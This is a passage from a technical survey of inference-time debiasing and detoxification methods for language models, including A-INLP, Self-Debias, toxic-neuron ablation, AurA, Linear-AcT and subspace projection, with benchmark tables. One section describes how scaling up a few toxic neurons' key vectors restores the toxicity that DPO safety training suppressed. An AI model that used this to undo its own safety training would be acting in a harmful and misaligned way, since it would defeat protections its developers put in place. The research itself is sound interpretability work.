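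2. It multiplies h by P and computes a second, filtered set of probabilities:

   p̂(w) = exp(w · Ph) / Σ exp(v · Ph), with the sum running over all tokens v

3. It mixes the two sets, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

   p(w) = α p̂(w) + (1 − α) p\*(w)

4. It draws the next token from the mixture, adds it to the text and starts again.

The edit comes after the last layer, so no attention head can restore the gender information before the model picks the token. But the word "woman" is still in the text, and the model processes it again when it computes the next hidden state, so the filter has to run at every step. After about twelve minutes of preparation, filtering increased the time for a sentence of average length from 1.12 to 1.21 seconds.

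### How α trades bias against fluency

The weight α can be the same for the whole text. In the toy example from the first section, the probabilities after "The woman worked as a" were 50.6% for "nurse" and 18.6% for "doctor", and removing the gender part made both 33.3%. With α = 0.5, "nurse" gets 42.0% and "doctor" 26.0%. If the filter makes the predictions for women and men identical, the gap between them in the mixture is exactly 1 − α times the original gap, or half of it when α = 0.5.

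Mixing also limits how much filtering can raise perplexity. Each token's probability is at least 1 − α times its original value, so perplexity can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). This means it can at most double when α = 0.5, but there is no limit when α = 1.

Liang and colleagues introduced the mixture because the full projection (α = 1) made rare and irrelevant words likely in GPT-2 and removed most of the probability from some sensible ones. The model's context vectors have similar dot products with many different word vectors, so a small change to the context can change how the words rank. The classifier also contributes to the problem. The male and female contexts in its training data differ in ways other than gender, so projecting out its weights removes some ordinary context as well.

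The alternative is to compute a new α for each token. Let V′ be the bias-sensitive words among GPT-2's most likely next tokens, and let q(w) be how strongly word w extends along the bias directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

α = Σ p\*(w) q(w) / Σ p\*(w), with both sums running over the words in V′

If "nurse" and "doctor" are the only sensitive words in the toy example, with q values of 0.6 and 0.2, then α is (0.506 × 0.6 + 0.186 × 0.2) / (0.506 + 0.186), or 0.49. At this stage, the list of sensitive words only sets the strength of the filter. The filter still affects every word, because projecting h changes every probability.

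Liang and colleagues wanted α to be large when many of the likely next words are sensitive. The formula does not quite do this, because it averages over only the sensitive words. If the only sensitive candidate had a probability of 0.1% and a q of 0.6, α would still be 0.6, and the filter would change the prediction substantially because of a word the model would almost never have chosen.

The researchers measured the trade-off between bias and accuracy by trying values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. To measure bias, they swapped the group in a context, for example from "he" to "she", and compared the two sets of next-word probabilities. To measure accuracy, they recorded the probability of the word that came next in the original text. In many of the plots, the first reductions in bias reduced accuracy very little, and later ones reduced it more. At α = 1, which is plain INLP, bias was lowest and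 accuracy worst. When they measured bias over whole generated sentences, computing α at each step consistently gave a better trade-off than any fixed value.

The researchers also tried subtracting a bias subspace found from word vectors, following Bolukbasi and colleagues, instead of using INLP. This barely changed the scores of most tokens and kept GPT-2's predictions intact, but they reported that it was not very effective at reducing bias.

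### What it did to GPT-2

On StereoSet, results were much better for religion than for gender. The language score in the table comes from StereoSet's check with nonsensical sentences, and a higher score is better.

| Items | Version | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-2 | 58.02 | 88.46 |
| Religion | INLP, 30 rounds | 55.91 | 82.83 |
| Religion | A-INLP, 30 rounds | 54.57 | 89.13 |
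| Religion | INLP, 15 rounds | 50.16 | 86.64 |
| Religion | A-INLP, 15 rounds | 49.98 | 88.55 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 62.67 | 93.28 |
| Gender | A-INLP, first setting | 61.87 | 92.14 |
| Gender | A-INLP, second setting | 60.56 | 91.68 |

For religion, A-INLP reached the ideal score without lowering the language score. Fifteen rounds of projection lowered the stereotype score more than 30 rounds did, although Liang and colleagues found elsewhere that more rounds remove more bias. StereoSet has few religion items, so chance may partly explain this. For gender, the best setting reduced the score by only 2.1 points.

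A-INLP could also reduce bias a good deal without affecting the stereotype score, because the score depends only on which of two sentences is likelier. In the toy example, "nurse" stays ahead of "doctor" for every α below 1, even though the gap shrinks steadily as α rises. The likelier sentence can change only if the filtered probabilities clearly favour the other one, for instance because its key word is more common in general.

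A second test used Sheng and colleagues' classifier, which rates how favorably a text portrays a group. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the share of texts about men and the share of texts about women that received each rating.

| Prompts | Rating | GPT-2 | A-INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, e.g. "was regarded as" | positive | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Respect | neutral | 13.4 | 0.0 |
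| Respect | negative | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Occupation, e.g. "worked as" | positive | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Occupation | neutral | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Occupation | negative | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The gaps almost disappeared for respect and roughly halved for occupation, except that the gap in positive ratings tripled from a very low level. This is the best evidence for A-INLP because it comes from text the model wrote freely. But it depends on an automatic classifier, and human readers noticed much less difference. Five annotators rated texts about religious groups from 1 to 5. Fairness rose from 3.93 to 4.00, while clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93 and content (whether the text makes realistic sense) fell from 4.99 to 4.93. The difference in fairness between texts about different groups shrank more, from 0.74 to 0.59.

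Some samples illustrate the ratings. GPT-2 continued "The muslim was known for" with extremism and terrorism, while A-INLP continued it with "his complexity". A-INLP also produced a harmless but barely fluent description of a Jewish person as an "ardent gardener who loved floral essences of fermented soy flavour and alcohol".

The method's weakest part is the classifier. When trained only on templates, it recognised the group in 91.4% of new template sentences but only 53.6% of contexts from real text. Adding real sentences and sentence fragments to the training data raised accuracy on real text to 63.7%, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. INLP can remove only what its classifiers find, so a filter built this way will miss much of the group information in ordinary prose. Liang and colleagues confirm that bias was much harder to reduce in real contexts than in templates.

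They also noticed that the first sensitive word matters most. Once the filter had changed that word, the rest of the text was less biased even with the filter switched off. A language model chooses each word based on the text so far, so a sentence that starts with "The woman worked as a lawyer" is likely to continue with something about law. If this holds generally, a filter could run for a few tokens instead of all of them.

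### An independent comparison

Meade and colleagues compared INLP with two other methods that leave the weights alone, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias.

SentenceDebias (Liang and colleagues, 2020) extends the word-vector method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to whole sentences. It uses the paired-sentence approach from the previous section, but with sentences from real text instead of templates. The method collects Wikipedia sentences containing words such as "he" or "actress" and pairs each with a copy in which the word is swapped for its counterpart. The model then turns every sentence into a vector, here by averaging the last layer's hidden states over all its tokens. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which the vectors vary, and the method subtracts them. In most uses there is only one such direction, according to *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes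 the method.

Timo Schick and colleagues proposed Self-Debias in 2021. It adjusts the model's next-word probabilities without editing its hidden states. The model computes these probabilities twice, once for the plain text and once with a sentence in front of it that invites bias, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". The method then scales down the plain-text probability of words that the added sentence made more likely. It needs no classifier or labelled data, but the model must be able to recognise discrimination when prompted for it.

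These are the results for GPT-2. The perplexity and GLUE figures are for the versions edited for gender. The last row shows a retraining method for comparison.

| Version | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 63.26 | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| INLP | 60.17 | 58.96 | 63.95 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 56.43 | 59.62 | 65.5 | 72.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.84 | 57.33 | 60.45 | 31.9 | – |
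| Retraining on swapped text | 64.02 | 57.31 | 63.55 | 35.3 | 74.2 |

INLP lowered the gender score by 2.5 points and raised perplexity by 41%, while the race and religion scores rose slightly. SentenceDebias lowered all three scores the most, but the version for gender more than doubled perplexity. A lower stereotype score is weak evidence of reduced bias when the model has also become this much worse at language. Self-Debias made smaller improvements with almost no increase in perplexity. Retraining did not do better than the filters, and it made the gender score worse.

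Results were similar on CrowS-Pairs, a second set of sentence pairs that differ in only a few words. Self-Debias again improved all three scores. SentenceDebias moved the religion score past 50, from 62.86 to 35.24, leaving it further from 50 than before. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religion items, and Meade and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such changes.

The researchers conclude that Self-Debias was the strongest method because it improved every score on both tests. This weakens the case for filtering representations, because Self-Debias does not change them. For the same reason, it cannot help when someone uses the hidden states for another purpose, such as ranking applicants with a classifier.

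GLUE is a collection of tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence about the edit's effect on text generation. The researchers trained the edited model further on each task before testing it, and they suggest that this training lets a model relearn what the edit removed. A model that generates text without further training can't relearn it this way.

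### Why the two studies differ

GPT-2's gender stereotype score fell in both studies, by 2.1 points with A-INLP in the first and by 2.5 with INLP in the second. The studies' results differ on religion and on the damage to the model.

Mixing probably explains most of the difference in damage. A-INLP always keeps part of the original prediction, whereas Meade and colleagues applied the projection in full (α = 1), which Liang and colleagues had already found to work poorly.

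StereoSet's language score, which Liang and colleagues reported alongside their stereotype scores, can miss damage to a model. In the comparison by Meade and colleagues, this score rose from 91.01 to 91.62 under INLP, while perplexity also rose, from 30.2 to 42.5. Ranking "our housekeeper is American" above "our housekeeper is computer" is easy, and a model can still do it after losing much of its ability to predict the exact next word. The steady language score of 88.5 is therefore weak evidence that A-INLP left GPT-2 unharmed, although the limit that mixing places on perplexity still applies.

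The classifiers also learned from different data. Meade and colleagues used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per class and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. During generation, the projection is applied to the hidden state of a single token, usually in an unfinished sentence, where the directions that separate sentence averages may not be the ones that matter. Liang and colleagues had added sentence fragments to their training data for this reason. The number of rounds differed too, as Meade and colleagues stopped after 10 classifiers for GPT-2, compared with 80 for BERT, because using more made GPT-2 unstable.

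Finally, the two studies almost certainly measured religious bias on different sets of items. Their gender scores for unedited GPT-2 agree to within 0.02 points, but their religion scores for it are 58.02 and 63.26. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 77 religion items in StereoSet's development set and 235 in its test set. A drop of 8 points is about 6 items in the development set and 19 in the test set. Liang and colleagues also tried many combinations of α and the number of rounds on StereoSet, which makes it more likely that one of them would score near 50 by chance. Their religion result should be repeated on new items before anyone relies on it.

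### Repeats on newer models

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models as a baseline for their own method, which trains small networks to edit a model's weights. Each cell below gives the gender stereotype score, followed by the language score.

| Model | Unedited | INLP | SentenceDebias | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 / 93.4 | 63.2 / 88.2 | 68.0 / 93.7 | 60.3 / 89.9 |
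| Gemma 2B | 69.3 / 94.6 | 52.2 / 82.1 | 68.9 / 91.9 | 65.7 / 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 / 93.6 | 69.2 / 94.0 | 68.4 / 93.0 | 61.8 / 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 / 95.8 | 68.2 / 94.4 | 68.6 / 95.6 | 65.5 / 55.8 |

The newer models started with higher stereotype scores than GPT-2, and projection did little to change them. On Mistral and Llama, INLP and SentenceDebias reduced the gender score by one to four points. The only large effect was from INLP on Gemma, which also lowered the language score by 12.5 points. Neither method changed the race score by more than 1.3 points on any of the three newer models.

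Self-Debias, which performed best in 2021, had language scores for gender of only 54% to 59% on the newer models, where random choice would give 50%. A model that scores this low cannot reliably distinguish a sensible sentence from nonsense, so its lower stereotype scores are not evidence of less bias.

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, tested more methods on seven models, including GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked the methods on each model on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and averaged the ranks over StereoSet and SEAT, a test of associations between sentence vectors. They could run Self-Debias only on StereoSet.

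| Method | Average rank for gender | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | −9.7 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | −0.5 |
| RLACE | 0.31 | −2.2 |
| Unedited model | 0.17 | 0 |

Every method beat the unedited model on gender, but the rankings don't show by how much. The researchers also resampled the test items to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. BERT's gender score, for example, was 61.24 plus or minus 1.89 points, so many of the gains in this literature are not much larger than the uncertainty of a single score. For race and religion, no method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT.

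Surprisingly, LEACE did worse than INLP, although it is the better method mathematically. One possible reason is that LEACE changes the hidden states so little. If INLP's extra rounds have the same effect here as Haghighatkhah and colleagues found with word vectors, part of INLP's advantage comes from changing the hidden states in ways that have little to do with gender.

Other recent studies still use the same projection. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies INLP and SentenceDebias to the last hidden states of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and compares this with applying them in a space shared between languages. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compares several techniques, including projecting a bias direction out of the second-to-last layer. It warns that reducing one bias can make others worse, which a single stereotype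 score for the targeted group would not reveal.

The instability that Liang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 also occurs in newer models. In *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025), a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the first attempts to edit hidden layers ended in "generative collapse". The study traced the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers through the layers and found that they diverged most in layers 15–20 of Llama and 12–15 of Qwen. It proposes adjusting the final token scores instead of the hidden layers.

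Newer methods still intervene word by word but do not apply a projection every time. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first uses a detector to check whether the current activations look biased, and adjusts them only if they do. This serves the same purpose as computing α at each step, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on six models. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) does not use hidden states. Instead, a second model checks each proposed token for bias and fluency. If the token fails, the second model writes a short criticism, such as that the word reinforces a stereotype about caregiving, and the first model tries again until a token passes or a limit is reached. This also works with commercial models whose internals users cannot access, but the second model must check every token, whereas A-INLP needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

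## Can toxicity be turned down neuron by neuron, or while the model writes?

The filters in the previous section edit the final hidden state as a whole. Toxicity researchers have also looked further inside the model for individual neurons that push the hidden state towards toxic words. These neurons are easy to find in GPT-2, but switching them off lowers toxicity only a little. Changing many neurons slightly, or moving activations to the values they take in harmless text, works considerably better.

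### Which words a neuron promotes

Because each neuron adds its value vector scaled by its activation, the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum, which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write in this form (leaving out constant terms):

feed-forward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer, kᵢ is the neuron's learned pattern (its key vector), vᵢ is its value vector and σ is the non-linear function. The value vectors don't change after training, so only the activations m depend on the text. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 value vectors in total.

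A neuron thus adds m (w · v) to the score of a word with output vector w. Since w · v is the same for every text, we can compute it for the whole vocabulary and sort the words by it. This is called projecting the value vector onto the vocabulary, and the neuron promotes the words at the top of the list.

Suppose w · v is 2 for "idiot", 0 for "person" and −1 for "friend". With an activation of 0.5, the neuron multiplies the odds of "idiot" over "person" by e¹, or 2.7. An activation of −0.5 reverses the order in which the neuron promotes the three words, and the odds of "friend" over "person" are multiplied by 1.6.

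### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 561,808 online comments, using GPT-2 Medium's last-layer hidden states averaged over each comment. The classifier identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They used its weights as a toxicity direction and selected the value vectors that pointed most closely in that direction.

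One of these, in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", or "delusional" and "hypocritical". Some promote sexual words instead of insults. One of the first three singular vectors computed from the 128 most toxic value vectors mostly promotes words for women's bodies. The single toxicity direction that a classifier learns therefore combines several kinds of content.

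The researchers then subtracted a fixed multiple of one such vector from the last hidden state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they provoke very toxic text. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred continuations over rejected ones more strongly than the original model does. They chose the multiple for each subtraction so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's.

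| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Minus the first singular vector | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Minus the classifier's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a fixed vector is cruder than projection, which removes only as much of a direction as the hidden state contains. Apart from the effect of the final rescaling, subtraction lowers each word's score by the same amount in every context, like a list of penalties for rude words. Even so, it achieved most of the toxicity reduction that DPO did.

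### Does DPO remove the toxic neurons?

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 training pairs for DPO, each with an ordinary GPT-2 continuation and a deliberately toxic one. They found that training barely changed the weights. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons were less active on the same prompts.

They attribute this to a shift in the hidden states. A neuron has a positive activation only if k · x is positive, and after DPO the hidden states had moved out of the regions where this holds for toxic neurons. Many tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers added up to this shift. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's non-linear function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction.

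To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it, which would explain why safety training is often easy to undo.

This result shows that these seven neurons can produce toxic text when amplified, but not that DPO works mainly by keeping their activations low. In the formula above, multiplying k by ten makes a neuron about ten times as active wherever it was already active, without changing where k · x is positive.

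### Switching off toxic neurons

If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, switching them off should have the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same model and prompts in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*.

| Edit to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Switch off the 100 most toxic neurons | 0.403 | 22.0 |
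| Switch off the 1,000 most toxic neurons | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Switch off 100, only those with positive activations | 0.384 | 21.8 |
| Switch off 1,000, only those with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| Set the toxic neurons that DPO turned down to their DPO levels | 0.335 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Switching off 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity less than switching off 100 because many toxic neurons had slightly negative activations on these prompts. A toxic value vector with a negative activation makes the text less toxic, so setting the activation to zero removes that effect. Leaving those neurons alone helped, but the best result still reduced toxicity far less than DPO did and raised perplexity by more than a third.

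Yang and colleagues then calculated how much each neuron contributed to DPO's effect. With t as the toxicity direction scaled to length 1, a neuron's contribution is

reduction = (m v before DPO − m v after DPO) · t

After DPO, somewhat more than half of the neurons wrote less toxicity into the hidden state, and the rest wrote more. The reductions totaled 48.0, but the increases cancelled most of them, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. Toxic neurons whose positive activations fell, the group Lee and colleagues had identified, supplied 31.8% of the 48.0. Another 37.3% came from "anti-toxic" neurons, whose value vectors point away from toxicity and whose negative activations moved closer to zero. The remaining 30.9% came from toxic neurons whose activations became more negative and anti-toxic neurons whose activations became more positive.

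The 31.8% figure makes the original explanation look worse than it is, because it is a share of the reductions before the increases are subtracted. Setting only those neurons to their DPO levels lowered the toxicity of the generated text from 0.453 to 0.335, about half the drop that DPO achieved. Setting all four groups to their DPO levels lowered it to 0.114, below the level DPO reached, because this edit leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. However, the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences also matched the real ones less closely.

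Yang and colleagues also object that multiplying key vectors by ten is unrealistic. When they repeated that experiment, perplexity rose to 37.3, compared with the 23.3 that Lee and colleagues had reported. But Yang and colleagues' own results weaken the objection, because doubling the key vectors was enough to bring toxicity back to 0.487, with a perplexity of 21.7.

### Why the rest of the model can still write toxic text

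Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model. They ranked the value vectors by how closely each aligned with a toxicity direction, then multiplied the activations of the top ones by factors between 0 and 0.8. Even setting the activations of the top 500 to zero lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

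This is because the hidden state is a sum, so many small terms can outweigh a few large ones. The table gives an invented example, with values measured along the toxicity direction.

| Neurons | Part of each value vector along the direction | Activation | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly toxic | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 slightly toxic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 200 slightly anti-toxic | −0.2 | −0.1 | 4 |

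Together these neurons add 12 units of toxicity. Switching off the strongly toxic neuron leaves 9 units, although none of the remaining value vectors looks toxic by itself.

Duan and colleagues found real cases like those in the last row. Several Qwen3 value vectors that count as non-toxic promote harmless tokens such as "stable" and "adjacent" when their activations are positive, but swear words when their activations are negative. Toxic vectors also promote harmless tokens when their activations are negative. A neuron therefore cannot be labelled toxic from its value vector alone. When the researchers chose the sign of every activation so that each vector pushed away from toxicity, Qwen3's toxicity score fell almost to zero. This shows that the signs matter, but not that such an edit would be useful, because garbled text would also score near zero.

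The researchers describe the remaining vectors as reconstructing the toxic content. That could mean other neurons become more active after the edit, or that they supplied most of the toxicity all along. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the neuron counts from Yang and colleagues favour the second. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO reduced toxicity by making 57,501 neurons each contribute slightly less of it, and 500 neurons are only 0.5% of the model's total.

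The same arithmetic explains why subtracting a multiple of a single value vector lowered toxicity to 0.305, while switching off 1,000 neurons lowered it only to 0.320. Switching off a neuron removes only what that neuron adds, whereas subtracting enough of its value vector also cancels what thousands of other neurons have written along the same direction. Duan and colleagues conclude that one has to remove a whole toxic subspace. Their method does this by editing the weights, which the next section covers.

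Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a later version of their paper, which also covers Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They changed the activations of about half of all neurons by a small percentage, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did and left perplexity about the same, but continuations matched real text slightly less well.

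The edit worked about as well with a simpler direction in place of the trained toxicity direction. This was the average vector of five swear words minus the average vector of five words such as "thanks" and "peace". Matching a classifier trained on labelled comments with so few words suggests that these tests mostly measure swearing, so a model could pass them and still write politely worded hostility.

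### AurA: damping neurons that detect toxicity

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) choose neurons by what they respond to rather than by the words they promote. Their method, AurA, turns each neuron down in proportion to how well its activation distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text.

1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. For each neuron, record its highest value in each comment, before the non-linear function.
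2. Calculate the neuron's AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic comment gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A neuron that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
3. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's value from then on by

   α = 1 − 2 (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its value, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. The researchers count every output of a linear layer outside attention as a neuron, so AurA acts on more than the neurons discussed so far.

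They compared AurA with simpler rules on MPT-7B, an open model from 2023. Setting the neurons that best detect toxicity to zero reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1, even with the number of neurons tuned. Halving their values reduced it by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, but this required tuning both the number of neurons and the strength. AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34, without any tuning. Zeroing or uniformly damping every neuron that AurA adjusts pushed perplexity above 1,000, and the model no longer worked.

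A neuron might detect toxicity without helping to produce it, for example if the model uses that neuron to understand an insult in the prompt. Damping random neurons raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity, so the neurons AurA selects do affect the output, although it still damps some that only detect toxicity.

These are the results on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell gives the toxicity score, then the perplexity on Wikipedia text. The zeroing results use the best number of neurons that kept the rise in perplexity below 2.

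| Model | No edit | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.348 / 28.90 | 0.289 / 28.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.346 / 8.99 | 0.180 / 9.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 / 7.39 | 0.389 / 7.38 | 0.243 / 7.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.131 / 7.92 | 0.218 / 7.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.103 / 6.78 | 0.173 / 6.96 |

AurA clearly beat zeroing on the GPT-2 and Falcon models but not on Llama 2 and Mistral. On Llama 2, zeroing lowered the average score on five common-sense tests from 53.1% to 48.9%, while AurA lowered it only to 52.9%, so AurA, the gentler method, may still be preferable there. On Mistral, zeroing lowered the score by only 0.3 points and gave lower toxicity and perplexity than AurA. Suau and colleagues suspect the cause is the newer type of feed-forward layer in these models, which multiplies two projections of the hidden state. Most current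 open models use that type, so AurA's advantage on older models may not carry over to them.

AurA's effect also depends heavily on the prompt. On Falcon 7B, it reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.3 after harmless prompts but only 1.4 after toxic ones. In a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions, AurA halved toxicity on average when the prompt told the model to be toxic, but it failed against some prompts that asked the model to be unethical or foolish. The researchers point out that the comments used to pick the neurons may not cover those ideas.

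### Moving activations from toxic to non-toxic values

AurA always moves activations towards zero, which may not be a normal value for a neuron. Affine editing avoids the same problem with orthogonal projection. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, apply a similar remedy to each activation separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, fits a straight line that maps the activation's values in toxic sentences to its values in non-toxic ones:

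T(a) = ω a + β

To fit it, one sorts both lists of values, pairs them in order, and finds the line with the lowest squared error. Suppose an activation takes the values −1, 1 and 3 in three toxic sentences, and −3, −2 and −1 in three non-toxic ones. The line is then T(a) = 0.5a − 2.5, which maps the toxic values exactly onto the non-toxic ones. AurA would multiply the toxic values by 0.11, giving −0.11, 0.11 and 0.33, none of which is typical of either kind of text.

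A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix of the original and mapped values, much like α in A-INLP. As in concept scrubbing, the researchers fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already in place. They map only values within the range seen in toxic sentences.

The table shows results for 1,000 prompts. The first toxicity figure is the percentage of continuations that a trained classifier labeled toxic, and the second is the percentage that Llama 3 8B Instruct labeled toxic. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Constant shift" adds the difference between the two average activations without rescaling.

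| Model and edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, Llama 3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 4.17 | 13.4 | 53.1 |
| with AurA | 2.12 | 9.0 | 53.0 |
| with a constant shift | 0.54 | 4.1 | 51.6 |
| with Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 4.1 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 5.80 | 15.0 | 65.3 |
| with AurA | 1.90 | 8.1 | 65.5 |
| with a constant shift | 1.38 | 5.6 | 64.7 |
| with Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 6.7 | 64.5 |

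Linear-AcT cut Gemma's toxicity by a factor of 7.5 as measured by the classifier, but only 3.2 as measured by Llama 3. It beat AurA on both measures, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the effect. However, Linear-AcT lowered Gemma's general knowledge score by 1.8 points, while AurA caused no measurable drop. The constant shift did as well as the fitted line, which suggests that the reduction in toxicity comes from moving the average activation to a normal value and that matching the spread adds little.

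A later method, LinEAS, fits the maps for all layers together. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues argue in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025) that fitting each map separately ignores its effects on later layers, so the maps generalise poorly. LinEAS does not change the model's weights, but it trains the maps for 1,000 steps, which makes it closer to retraining than the other methods here. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, it cut Gemma 2 2B's toxicity by a factor of 5.5.

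On Gemma and a small Qwen model, LinEAS matched or beat reinforcement learning fine-tuning on the same sentences, even though the classifier that graded the test also supplied the reward for fine-tuning. Instructing the models to continue "in a non-toxic way" increased toxicity.

LinEAS can also penalise the number of activations it changes. Rodríguez and colleagues report that, with this penalty, it gets better results than earlier methods while changing 100 to 1,000 times fewer neurons. This does not contradict the failure of ablation, because a map can push an activation past zero and so offset the contributions of other neurons.

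All these maps also change activations when the text is harmless. In the example above, an activation of −1 is normal for non-toxic text, but the map still moves it to −3. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the strength of such methods as the model writes. Adding it to LinEAS and two other methods on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving ability.

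### Removing a toxic subspace from the last hidden state

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) edits the final hidden state, as earlier work did, but finds the subspace in a new way.

1. The model continues 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and a classifier scores each continuation.
2. The researchers remove one token at a time and score the text again. If the score falls by at least 0.5, they label that token toxic.
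3. For each toxic token y, they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state. This is the direction in which a small change would make the token likelier fastest.
4. They scale the gradients to length 1, stack them in a matrix and keep the first 1,024 singular vectors. P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace these span.
5. While the model writes, they replace each final hidden state h with

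   h′ = h − β P h

The strength β is 0.5 for Mistral 7B, and the other models have their own values. The gradient in step 3 has a simple form if the scores are dot products with h:

gradient = w(y) − Σ P(v) w(v), with the sum running over all tokens v

The subspace is built from differences between a toxic token's output vector and the average output vector, an average weighted by the model's current predictions. It therefore consists largely of the output vectors of words that made texts toxic. The classifier scores whole passages, which helps it identify words that are offensive in context, but the edit itself works on vocabulary.

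Toxicity in the table is the average score, in percent, for the first 20 tokens the model writes after each of the 1,199 hardest prompts. DeTox is a weight edit described in the next section.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Subspace removed | DeTox | Perplexity, unedited | Subspace removed | DeTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.3 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
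| GPT-J 6B | 50.9 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 | 53.9 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 33.5 |

On the three larger models, removing the subspace lowered toxicity by 29% to 38% and raised perplexity by 15% to 36%. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed within half a point, which suggests the models can still choose between given answers but doesn't show that they still write fluently. When the edited Mistral continued an angry question about "getting", it wrote about a job in the service industry and then repeated "I'm a writer". That continuation got a toxicity score of 0.0007.

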